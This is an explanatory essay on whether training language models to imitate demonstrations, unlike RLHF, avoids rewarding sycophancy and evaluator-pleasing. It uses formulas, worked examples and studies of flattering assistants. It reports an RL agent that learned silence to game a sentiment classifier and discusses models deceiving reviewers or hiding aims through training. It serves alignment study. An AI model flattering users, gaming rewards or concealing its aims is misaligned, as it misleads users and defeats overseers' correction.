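# Imitating human demonstrations as a way to avoid rewarding AI for pleasing its evaluators

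## Learning from demonstrations and learning from approval

A user asks an AI assistant to analyse John Donne's poem "Song" but wrongly attributes it to Sylvia Plath. The assistant can correct the mistake or discuss the poem as if Plath wrote it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave five assistants 300 prompts of this kind, built from 15 famous poems. They first checked that each assistant could name the true poet when asked directly. The assistants still frequently repeated the user's mistake.

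Ignorance does not explain those answers, so the cause may lie in the training. Companies usually train assistants partly on human approval. People, or a model fitted to people's judgements, score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. If the people scoring like to see a user agreed with, or miss a convincing error, the training rewards flattery and error along with quality. Imitation learning may avoid this. The developer trains the model to produce answers like the good examples it is given, and nobody has to score anything the model writes. People disagree about whether this removes the reward for pleasing evaluators, and about how much less useful it makes the model.

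### How a language model becomes an assistant

The first stage is text prediction. A developer collects a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts a neural network until it gives high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in that text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz sheet.

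Text prediction is already a kind of imitation. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the training text and the model's output. A model that fit perfectly would reproduce the frequencies in the text, including those of mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that if half of people believe a misconception, a model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it half the time.

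Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next, using the same training loss on different data. Each example is a demonstration, which is a prompt with a full answer. The loss counts only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to respond rather than to predict what users will ask. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, and their SFT dataset had about 13,000 training prompts.

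The demonstrator (whoever produced the answer) can be a person or another model. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an openly documented model, with SFT on roughly a million examples, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes SFT on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models." Machine learning has long used imitation. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, observed that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, with reinforcement learning the most obvious exception.

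Approval-based training follows SFT, and its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The assistant then generated answers to 31,000 prompts without human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of answers that the reward model scored highly.

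The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

> P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices. This process does not distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for a confident tone, so if both influenced the raters, r will reflect both.

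In practice these stages are not fully separate. Ouyang and colleagues chose among versions of their SFT model by the reward model's score, so approval influenced even the model trained only on demonstrations. Recipes have also grown longer. Tülu 3 followed SFT with training on about a million preference pairs, then with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, and involve no human judgement. By 2026, as Lambert describes, several developers were training specialist models by SFT and heavy reinforcement learning, then distilling them into one final model. That final model again learns from teachers, but reinforcement learning has already shaped what they teach.

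### The two objectives

Let x be a prompt, y an answer, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that answer. SFT looks for the model that does best on this:

> **SFT:** maximise the average of log π(y | x), over pairs (x, y) from the demonstrations

RLHF looks for the model that does best on this:

> **RLHF:** maximise the average of r(x, y) minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀), over prompts x and answers y that the model itself generates

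SFT maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrated answers. RLHF maximises the average reward of the model's own answers, minus a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model before this stage (normally the SFT model). The constant β sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is only accurate for answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the assistant may end up giving only a few high-scoring replies.

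The RLHF objective includes the raters' opinion, r, and the SFT objective does not. This difference is the formal basis for hoping that imitation avoids evaluator-pleasing. A reinforcement learning step raises the log-probability of an answer the model has sampled, in proportion to its reward, while an SFT step raises the log-probability of the demonstrated answer. But *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the SFT step can be written as a reinforcement learning step whose reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, with extra weight where the model gave the demonstration a low probability. Read this way, imitation rewards matching the demonstrator, so the behavior it encourages depends on what the demonstrators did and on who chose their work.

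The RLHF objective also has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

> π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, so it reweights the distribution produced by earlier training stages. The effect is slight when β is large, but when β is small, even a modest difference in reward can change the mix of answers a great deal.

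Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts this formula to find the reward for which a given model would be the best one. That reward is β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the common term cancels, and train the model directly on the raters' choices. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop, but it still relies on raters and optimises the same objective as RLHF, so it raises the same concern about training models to produce what raters like.

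### Pleasing a rater and pleasing a user

Evaluator-pleasing is behaviour that wins a rater's approval without being better by the standard the rater is meant to apply. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or giving way to the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, likewise count only "inappropriate agreement", where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

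Pleasing raters and deferring to users often coincide, but InstructGPT sometimes did one without the other. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged like this because their instructions told raters to reward epistemic humility. If they are right, the model had learned a style that raters scored well, even though this user had expressed no belief to flatter. Another prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data had too few prompts with false premises, and they don't suggest that raters liked the answer.

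Part of the confusion comes from the word "sycophancy," which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces in this field to the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. In 2021 she described sycophants as people who do whatever makes you happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of your instructions. That is close to pleasing evaluators, but the definition now popular is narrower, covering answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

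The people who rate a model's answers are often not the people who use it. The InstructGPT raters were contractors judging prompts that mostly came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who sees only the prompt may mistake what the customer wanted. A contractor has no stake in a stranger's theory about a poem and might mark down an answer that indulges it. Other arrangements bring the two roles closer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare three preference datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose as though they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compare answers as part of a project about differing values. Raters sometimes prefer sycophantic answers, but how often depends on who the raters are.

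When users rate a model's responses, flattering the user is also a way of pleasing the evaluator. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. The company blamed a combination of changes that had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and thought the user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

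Most benchmarks cannot distinguish the two, because they measure only behaviour towards the user. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three typical ones in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, a set by Perez and colleagues counts how often it sides with an opinion the user has just expressed, and ELEPHANT counts how often it protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's methods in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and found none that measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic answers. They suggest a plainer name, such as "agreeableness bias", for results obtained without human judges.

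A high score on such a test is therefore only indirect evidence about raters. The model may agree because raters rewarded agreement, or because agreement was common in the text and demonstrations it copied. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues more generally that a single score shows how much a model agrees but not why.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured approval as well as accuracy, which is less common. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions, ran benchmarks on each version, and had about 400 people either discuss policy with one version or get its feedback on their emails. Under repeated challenge on factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6%, and a version told to agree almost regardless 8.7%. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less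 satisfying than the others, but they rated the version told to agree no significantly better than the uninstructed one. Approval did not simply rise as the model gave way more, which a benchmark score alone would not have shown. The participants were users rating their own conversations, so the result may not apply to hired raters.

### A numerical example and four views

Prompts like the one about Donne's poem, in which the user states a false belief, can illustrate the disagreement over imitation. Suppose every answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it, and demonstrators agree 30% of the time and correct it 70% of the time. Suppose also that raters, who judge answers one at a time, approve 80% of agreeing answers and 50% of correcting ones.

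| | Agreeing answer | Correcting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share among demonstrations | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that a rater approves | 80% | 50% |

The figures are hypothetical. The raters' job is to reward accuracy, so the correcting answer is better by their own standard, and the 30-point difference in approval creates an incentive for evaluator-pleasing and, in this case, for sycophancy. The demonstrators' 30% is a separate quantity, and the example doesn't specify its cause. Some demonstrators may share the false belief, and others may know better but prefer not to contradict anyone.

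People hold four views about imitation, and some of them are compatible. One is that imitation removes the incentive to please, because a model trained only to copy demonstrators isn't rewarded when raters favor agreement. Another is that imitation passes on people's own approval-seeking, since demonstrators who agree in order to be liked teach the model to do the same. A third is that the incentive returns when raters choose which demonstrations to keep, as developers seldom train on all the demonstrations they collect. The fourth is that imitation alone is too weak to make a good assistant, so developers also need to train on approval, even if it rewards some of the wrong things.

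## The view that imitation removes the incentive to please

The case for this view is that SFT, unlike RLHF, never scores the model's own attempts at an answer. If the model happens on a new way to impress raters, SFT does not reinforce it as RLHF would.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes a warning that a model trained with RLHF does whatever it has learned will make the reviewer press "approve", even if that means deceiving the reviewer. Pure imitation doesn't train the model on a reviewer's approval.

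### What each update reinforces

Both methods change the model's parameters in small steps. Write ∇ log π(y | x) for the change in parameters that most quickly raises the log-probability of answer y. Leaving out RLHF's KL penalty for the moment, the average steps are:

> **SFT:** average of ∇ log π(y | x), over pairs (x, y) from the demonstrations
>
> **RLHF:** average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), over prompts x and answers y that the model itself generates

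The example of the false belief makes the difference concrete. Give the model a single adjustable number θ, and let its chance of agreeing be p = σ(θ). If q is the demonstrators' share of agreeing answers (30% in the example), the steps in θ work out as:

> **SFT:** q − p
>
> **RLHF:** p(1 − p) · (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting)

The SFT step shrinks to zero as p, the model's rate of agreeing, approaches q, the rate in the demonstrations. If q is 30%, models that start out agreeing 50% and 10% of the time both move to 30% and stop there, regardless of what raters prefer.

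The RLHF step has no such equilibrium. If the reward is simply the chance of approval, agreeing earns 0.8 and correcting earns 0.5, so the step raises p at every value between 0 and 1. Agreement keeps rising until something else stops it, normally the KL penalty. The demonstrators' 30% only sets the model's starting point.

Wu and colleagues showed that SFT in effect rewards an exact match with the demonstration, so imitation has a reward too, but it doesn't depend on how much raters would like the reply. For example, if the demonstrator politely corrects the user and the model instead produces a warmer reply that every rater would prefer, the model gets a reward of 0, as it would for gibberish.

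Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, accepts this part of the case. In an online discussion of the method's risks, he gave what he called a simple reason why imitation is safer. An imitator won't deliberately do things that its demonstrator wouldn't do, whereas RLHF may produce very creative ways of getting reward, some of which may be harmful. The word "deliberately" matters because an imitator can still get a fact wrong that its demonstrator knew, and a rater might like the mistake. But its training doesn't favour mistakes that raters like over ones they don't.

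Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give an example of reinforcement learning finding such a route. They had two models continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's lines, and an agent built on the same model wrote the teacher's. An automatic sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent's reward depended on that score. They also capped the agent's KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats (the natural unit of information) for the whole conversation.

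The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, which the agent could collect repeatedly. With the larger cap of 20 nats, the agent also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which made room for more replies. A cap of 10 nats allows the agent to settle on behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the base model's training data had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

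Their explanation is that an imitator with limited data can't rule out everything its demonstrators would never do, so it gives such behaviour a small probability. Sampling from the imitator rarely produces this behaviour, but reinforcement learning finds it if it increases reward. A KL penalty is only a partial defence, because it keeps the model close to the imitator rather than to the demonstrators. In this experiment the reward came from a classifier and the resulting behaviour was silence rather than flattery, so the result is evidence about the search for reward in general. Whether that search leads towards agreeing with users depends on what raters reward.

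### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions under which it does. They begin with the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which each answer's weight is exp(r/β). Call k = 1/β the optimisation pressure, so that a weaker KL penalty means a higher pressure. Let g be any measurable feature of an answer. Here g is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of g after training is a weighted average over the answers that the model gave before:

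> average of g after training = E[ g · e^(kr) ] / E[ e^(kr) ]

E stands for an average over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the starting average, E[g], gives their first theorem:

> change in the average of g = Cov( g, e^(kr) ) / E[ e^(kr) ]

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore makes agreement more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, the agreeing ones tend to have the larger reward weights. For a yes-or-no feature the formula becomes simpler still. If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^(kr) of agreeing and correcting answers, then:

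> change in agreement = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / E[ e^(kr) ]

If the reward in the example is the chance of approval and the pressure is 5, agreeing answers have weight e^4, about 54.6, and correcting answers have weight e^2.5, about 12.2. The average weight is 24.9, so agreement rises by 0.21 × 42.4 / 24.9, or 36 percentage points, from 30% to 66%. At pressure 10 it reaches 90%. A model that imitates the demonstrators exactly stays at 30%, because its training includes no reward that could covary with agreement.

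Changing the assumptions shows how much depends on the demonstrators and on the raters:

| Demonstrators agree | Raters' approval favours | Imitation only | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | agreement, by 30 points | 30% | 37% | 66% | 90% |
| 1% | agreement, by 30 points | 1% | 1% | 4% | 17% |
| 30% | correction, by 30 points | 30% | 24% | 9% | 2% |

If demonstrators almost never agree with false beliefs, RLHF has little to amplify, because p(1 − p) is close to zero when p, the probability of agreeing, is small. Strong optimization pressure can still make this rare habit noticeable. The bottom row shows a disadvantage of imitation. When raters favour accuracy, RLHF makes the model more accurate than its demonstrators, while an exact imitator is only as accurate as they are.

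The same arithmetic applies to the newly found trick. Suppose the imitator supports the user's false belief with an invented quotation one time in a thousand, and every rater who sees the quotation approves. In the example's original setting, such answers make up about 2% of the total at pressure 10, 15% at pressure 20 and 57% at pressure 30.

At low pressure, a simpler test works. Training increases agreement if agreeing answers receive more reward on average than correcting ones. This is because the weight e^(kr) is close to 1 + kr at low pressure, so the change in agreement is roughly k · p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. In the example, this approximation gives a rise of 6.3 points at pressure 1, and the exact figure is 6.6.

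The test can fail at higher pressure, because exponential weights give great importance to a few very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while one correcting answer in ten gets 5 and the others get 0. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward (1 against 0.5), so training favours them at light pressure. But at pressure 1, correcting answers have an average weight of 15.7, against 2.7 for agreeing ones, so training favours correction. A few brilliant corrections could therefore, in principle, make training favour correction even when agreement has a slightly higher average reward, and a few very persuasive endorsements of an error could just as easily make it favour agreement when truthful answers have the higher average.

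### From raters' choices to a biased reward

In practice the reward comes from raters' comparisons, not approval probabilities, so the amplification argument also depends on a link between biased comparisons and a biased reward. Shapira and colleagues find this link in mixed pairs, where a rater chooses between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. A comparison between two agreeing answers doesn't show how raters weigh agreement against correction.

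If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model has enough data and capacity to fit them, then the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over the mixed pairs, equal the mean reward gap between the agreeing answer and the other one. The reward then favours agreement exactly when this average is above zero. If the choices don't quite follow the formula, the reward still favours agreement as long as the raters' bias toward agreement is large enough compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

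Suppose the raters in the example pick whichever answer they approve of, and toss a coin if they approve of both or neither. The agreeing answer then wins 65% of mixed pairs, which gives a fitted reward gap of log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. That is roughly twice the 0.3 used above, so half the pressure would have the same effect. The percentages in the table therefore depend on the scale of the reward as well as on the penalty, and are not a forecast for any real assistant.

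Counting wins isn't enough to establish the bias. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, about −0.09, because the few very bad answers lower the average more than the many narrow wins raise it.

Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the user's misconception and prefer the answer that looks right to them. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be worst when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers to it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

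They did test how often real reward models score agreement above accuracy. They used prompts from Sharma and colleagues in which a user suggests an answer to a factual question, or objects to the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored these with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three models, regardless of size.

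They then sampled several answers to each prompt from a separate SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement with the user more likely on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. So the reward gap measured on one model's answers predicted whether selection would make another model's answers more or less likely to agree. After RLHF, the SFT model also agreed with users' errors more often across the full set of prompts.

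These results fit the theory, with some reservations. The instruction to support the user may have made answers more encouraging or confident in tone as well as more agreeable. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so part of the reward gap may reflect a preference about style. The reward models were also small by commercial standards. They scored the agreeable answer higher on 30–40% of prompts and the correction higher on most, so the results support a claim about a large class of prompts but don't show that human approval always pushes towards sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification, but they haven't tried it in training.

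### Whether a predictor has a stake in outcomes

Some participants in Christiano's discussion went further and argued that a model which only predicts text has nothing to gain from the effects of its predictions. It can write a manipulative character's lines without wanting anything from the reader, and its training gives it no reason to choose a less accurate token now to bring about a later result. *FAQ*, an explainer on "goal agnosticism", describes such a system as an agent that cares only about which output goes with which input. The system already has complete control over its outputs, so it has no default incentive to act on the rest of the world.

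*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero (2026), turns this idea into a design rule. LawZero is trying to build a highly intelligent predictor with no goals of its own. The rule, called consequence invariance, is that no training update may depend on what the model's predictions lead to in the world. Ordinary reinforcement learning breaks this rule, but SFT on a fixed set of demonstrations seems to satisfy it, because the demonstrator has finished writing before training starts and nothing the model produces can change the target.

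Performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts, is a difficult case for the rule. A predictor that took account of its own influence could have an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Something similar could happen to an assistant if its developers kept collecting new demonstrations from people who had picked up habits from its answers, because its output would then affect what it was later trained to copy.

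It is also unclear how far the claim applies beyond base models. Fornasiere and colleagues consider a model of human text free of goals only in its role as a predictor of its training text. They say that instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and the software around a deployed model can easily make it goal-directed. SFT on an assistant's demonstrations is a form of instruction tuning. They add that sampling from a text predictor often yields goal-directed behaviour anyway, because the people it imitates have goals.

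Christiano was sceptical for other reasons. He thought almost all the differences his opponents described between base models and models trained by RLHF already appeared with supervised fine-tuning. He could not see what important safety property a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text, and said the idea felt to him like magical thinking. Developers know that training optimises predictive models for log-probability and RLHF models for reward, but they don't know what either kind of model is itself trying to achieve, if anything. He did agree that models trained by RLHF will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, including by manipulating them.

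The comparison of the two updates holds whoever is right about this. Whether the trained model has aims is a separate question that the loss function doesn't settle. It matters if a model could acquire an aim, such as winning approval, without ever being rewarded for it.

### Whether an imitator could acquire aims of its own

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that imitation could produce a model that pursues some goal much further than any demonstrator would. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model biased toward simple explanations, trained to reproduce those decisions, should learn something close to the process behind them, including the planning. But it probably won't recover the process exactly. People plan over a limited period, or stop caring about more of something once they have enough of it, and the model might learn to plan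 without learning these limits.

Krueger does not apply this to approval, but it is easy to do so. A demonstrator may want the reader's approval, but honesty and patience limit what they will do to get it. A model that copied the desire without those limits would try harder to please than any of its demonstrators, even though no rater had ever scored it. If that can happen, removing the raters does not rule out a stronger drive to please.

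Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is. He concedes that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless, and that developers might rule out such planners by restricting the kinds of model they train.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that the training data would be evidence against the stronger planner. They take Krueger's argument to be that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations may settle on the former. But the learner has to explain all of its data, and a model of people as perfect planners would do badly at predicting when they make half-hearted efforts, miss opportunities or stop early. The learner could treat people as ordinary in most situations and as perfect planners in a few, but that explanation is more complicated than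 treating them as ordinary throughout. If the learner stopped just short of the right explanation, a small change would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such changes.

Krueger had come across a version of this argument in an online exchange and called it very good, but he was not sure it was decisive. He thought a neural network might suddenly learn to plan in general, and only later learn the human limits, heuristics and restrictions. In between, it would plan, but not yet like a person. Cohen and Hutter's argument applies best to a learner that has finished fitting its data, which a model at this stage has not.

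A model might protect an aim that appeared during such a period. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described how a model with its own aim might behave well throughout training so that training would leave the aim unchanged. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely in an imitator. To keep its loss low, an imitator must contain a part that works out what a person would do. The part with the separate aim, which they call a subagent, is then useful during training only for letting the imitation through, and a constant "yes" would do that equally well. Gradient updates would therefore tend to repurpose the subagent's parameters, for instance to spot exceptions and so make the imitation more accurate. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognise both images and music and then trains only on images. The network gets worse at recognising music as the shared parameters shift towards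 images.

They don't present this argument as a proof. It depends on the network's architecture and is harder to make when the same parameters serve both the imitation and the subagent. They also argue that a subagent would have little reason to think about its future. Its actions affect only the current prediction, so training doesn't require it to represent a world that continues after the next update.

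Neither side offers an experiment. On reasoning alone, Cohen and Hutter have the stronger case for a well-trained imitator in familiar situations, where the data contain plenty of evidence of how people hold back. Their case is weaker for a half-trained model, or for one in circumstances its demonstrators never faced. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* favours imitation but makes the safety of imitation depend on the same two conditions. The copy must keep acting like the person in new circumstances, and its goals must come from that person rather than from an optimiser that has formed inside the model.

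Even if both conditions hold, the imitator in the example still agrees with the user's false belief 30% of the time. The comparison with RLHF shows only that imitation adds no incentive to exceed the demonstrators' rate. SFT can still make a model more agreeable than it was before, since a base model that agreed 10% of the time would triple its rate by learning to match these demonstrators. Some of those demonstrators may also have agreed in order to be liked, so the model may learn to imitate answers that were meant to please.

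## The view that imitation copies approval-seeking from the demonstrators

People flatter each other, soften bad news and agree with things they doubt, and a model trained on their demonstrations will pick up the same habits. This objection is more serious if demonstrators do these things often, or if they are models that developers had already trained on evaluators' approval, as many demonstrators now are.

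### Why people please each other

In 1955 the sociologist Erving Goffman described how people in conversation protect one another's "face", the self-image they want to keep. In their work on politeness, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (1987) distinguished positive face, the wish for approval, from negative face, the wish to be free of imposition. Telling a friend that a weak poem is promising protects the friend's positive face. Someone who knows a colleague's figures are wrong but writes "you might want to check these" is protecting the colleague's negative face. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to chatbots and defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's face.

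Politeness is partly a convention, but people also please each other for gain. Psychologists use the word "ingratiation" for the flattery, agreement and favours people use to try to make someone like them. Survey respondents also overstate how often they vote and understate how much they drink, which researchers call social desirability bias. A model trained on what such people write learns both the flattery and the misreporting, because both are in the text.

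The wish for approval may even be innate, and people feel it without an audience. They imagine what a friend or a hero would think of them and feel proud or ashamed. If the wish is innate, its traces will be nearly everywhere in human text, and no developer could remove them by choosing demonstrators carefully.

But the desire for approval also restrains people. Someone who admires a teacher's scrupulous honesty would like that teacher's praise but would be ashamed to win it with a lie, and would feel that shame while still considering the lie. A faithful copy of human approval-seeking would include this reluctance. A reward model provides no such restraint, since a high score counts the same however the answer earned it. However, SFT copies only outward behavior, so Krueger's worry about missing human limits remains.

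### How a model learns to agree

A language model learns how likely agreement is given the prompt, including everything the user has said, so it can learn to agree more with some users than with others.

Suppose that a quarter of the users talking to the demonstrators who agree with a false belief 30% of the time state the belief with great confidence, and the rest mention it in passing. The demonstrators agree with 60% of the confident users and 20% of the others, which gives 30% overall. A model that fits the demonstrations well will learn both rates and the cues that distinguish the two groups of users. It will therefore defer more often to confident people, even though nobody has rewarded it for doing so.

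The comparison also helps separate deference from ignorance. Demonstrators who shared the false belief would endorse it however confidently the user stated it, so the 40-point difference comes from how the demonstrators react to the user. That reaction is a fault unless they had good reason to treat the user's confidence as evidence.

What users see depends as well on how the developer turns probabilities into text. Sampling at temperature 1 draws answers with the probabilities the model has learned, so it reproduces the demonstrators' rates. Lower temperatures favour the likelier option. With two possible answers and a learned probability p of agreeing, temperature T gives:

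> chance of agreeing = p^(1/T) / ( p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) )

As T approaches zero, the model always gives the likelier answer.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 | Always the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident users (demonstrators agree 60%) | 60% | 66% | 100% |
| Other users (demonstrators agree 20%) | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| All users | 30% | 23% | 25% |

If a model always chooses the likeliest answer, a 60% tendency to agree with confident users becomes a certainty, and a 20% tendency to agree with other users disappears. Overall agreement falls slightly, so an average over all users would suggest a small improvement, even though confident users are now never corrected.

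Real models choose one token at a time, which can favour agreement further if agreeing answers are more alike than correcting ones. Suppose 30% of the demonstrations agree with the user and all open with "Yes", while the other 70% correct the user and are split evenly among three other opening words. "Yes" is the most likely first word, at 30% against about 23% for each of the others. A model that always takes the most likely token will open with "Yes" every time, although most demonstrations correct the user.

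### How much people please: the human baselines in ELEPHANT

The hypothetical 30% needs replacing with a measurement, and ELEPHANT is one of the few benchmarks that score people and assistants on the same prompts. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 assistants between March and September 2025, among them GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used four sets of prompts:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice, with human answers, from earlier studies that compared human and chatbot advice
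- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all with the verdict that the poster was at fault
- 3,777 statements from an advice forum that rest on a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me"
- 1,591 pairs of posts that tell one conflict from both sides, with GPT-4o writing the wrongdoer's version

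GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed any of three behaviours. Validation means affirming the user's feelings or perspective. Indirectness means hedging or making vague suggestions where clear guidance was possible. Framing means accepting the user's premises without questioning them. For each behaviour the score is a difference between two rates:

> score = share of the assistant's answers that show it − share of the human answers that show it

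Three annotators labelled 450 of the answers by hand, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time on every measure.

On the open-ended requests, people validated the asker in 22% of answers and the assistants did so in 72%. Yang and colleagues later ran the judge over the released human answers again, for both the advice requests and the Reddit posts, and got similar figures for the advice requests:

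| | Assistants, advice requests | People, advice requests | People, advice requests (rescored) | People, posters at fault (rescored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% | 19% | 7% |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% | 19% | 4% |
| Accepting the framing | 88% | 60% | 63% | 65% |

An earlier version of the work, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), also measured how often advice offered only ways of coping, such as taking deep breaths, and nothing that would change the situation. People gave only coping advice in 17% of answers, and assistants did so in 53%.

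When the Reddit poster was at fault, the assistants scored higher than people by 50 points on validation, 57 on indirectness and 34 on accepting the poster's framing. The framing figure is the least certain. Alibaba's Qwen model scored 50 points above people on framing, which is possible only if people accepted the poster's framing at most half the time, but in Yang and colleagues' rescoring, people accepted it 65% of the time. However, Gemini validated posters at fault about as often as people did and accepted their framing less often, so a commercial assistant need not be more pleasing than a person on every measure.

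The paired posts test whether an assistant sides with whoever is asking. When told to answer only whether the poster was in the wrong, the assistants cleared both sides in 48% of pairs on average, ranging from 15% for Claude and Gemini to 68% for a small Llama model. There are no human answers to compare these with. Cheng and colleagues assume that a person would back only one side, which is true of someone who hears both stories but less obviously true of a friend who hears one.

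*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% looks like a difference in percentage points, because a chart from the study, which The Decoder reproduced, shows a human rate of 39% and the models 38 to 55 points above it.

So people do please the asker, though much less than these assistants do. The evidence for the objection is strongest on framing, where people accepted the asker's premises in about 60% of answers. An assistant that copied them exactly would leave most doubtful premises unchallenged, and one that always chose the more likely response might almost never challenge them.

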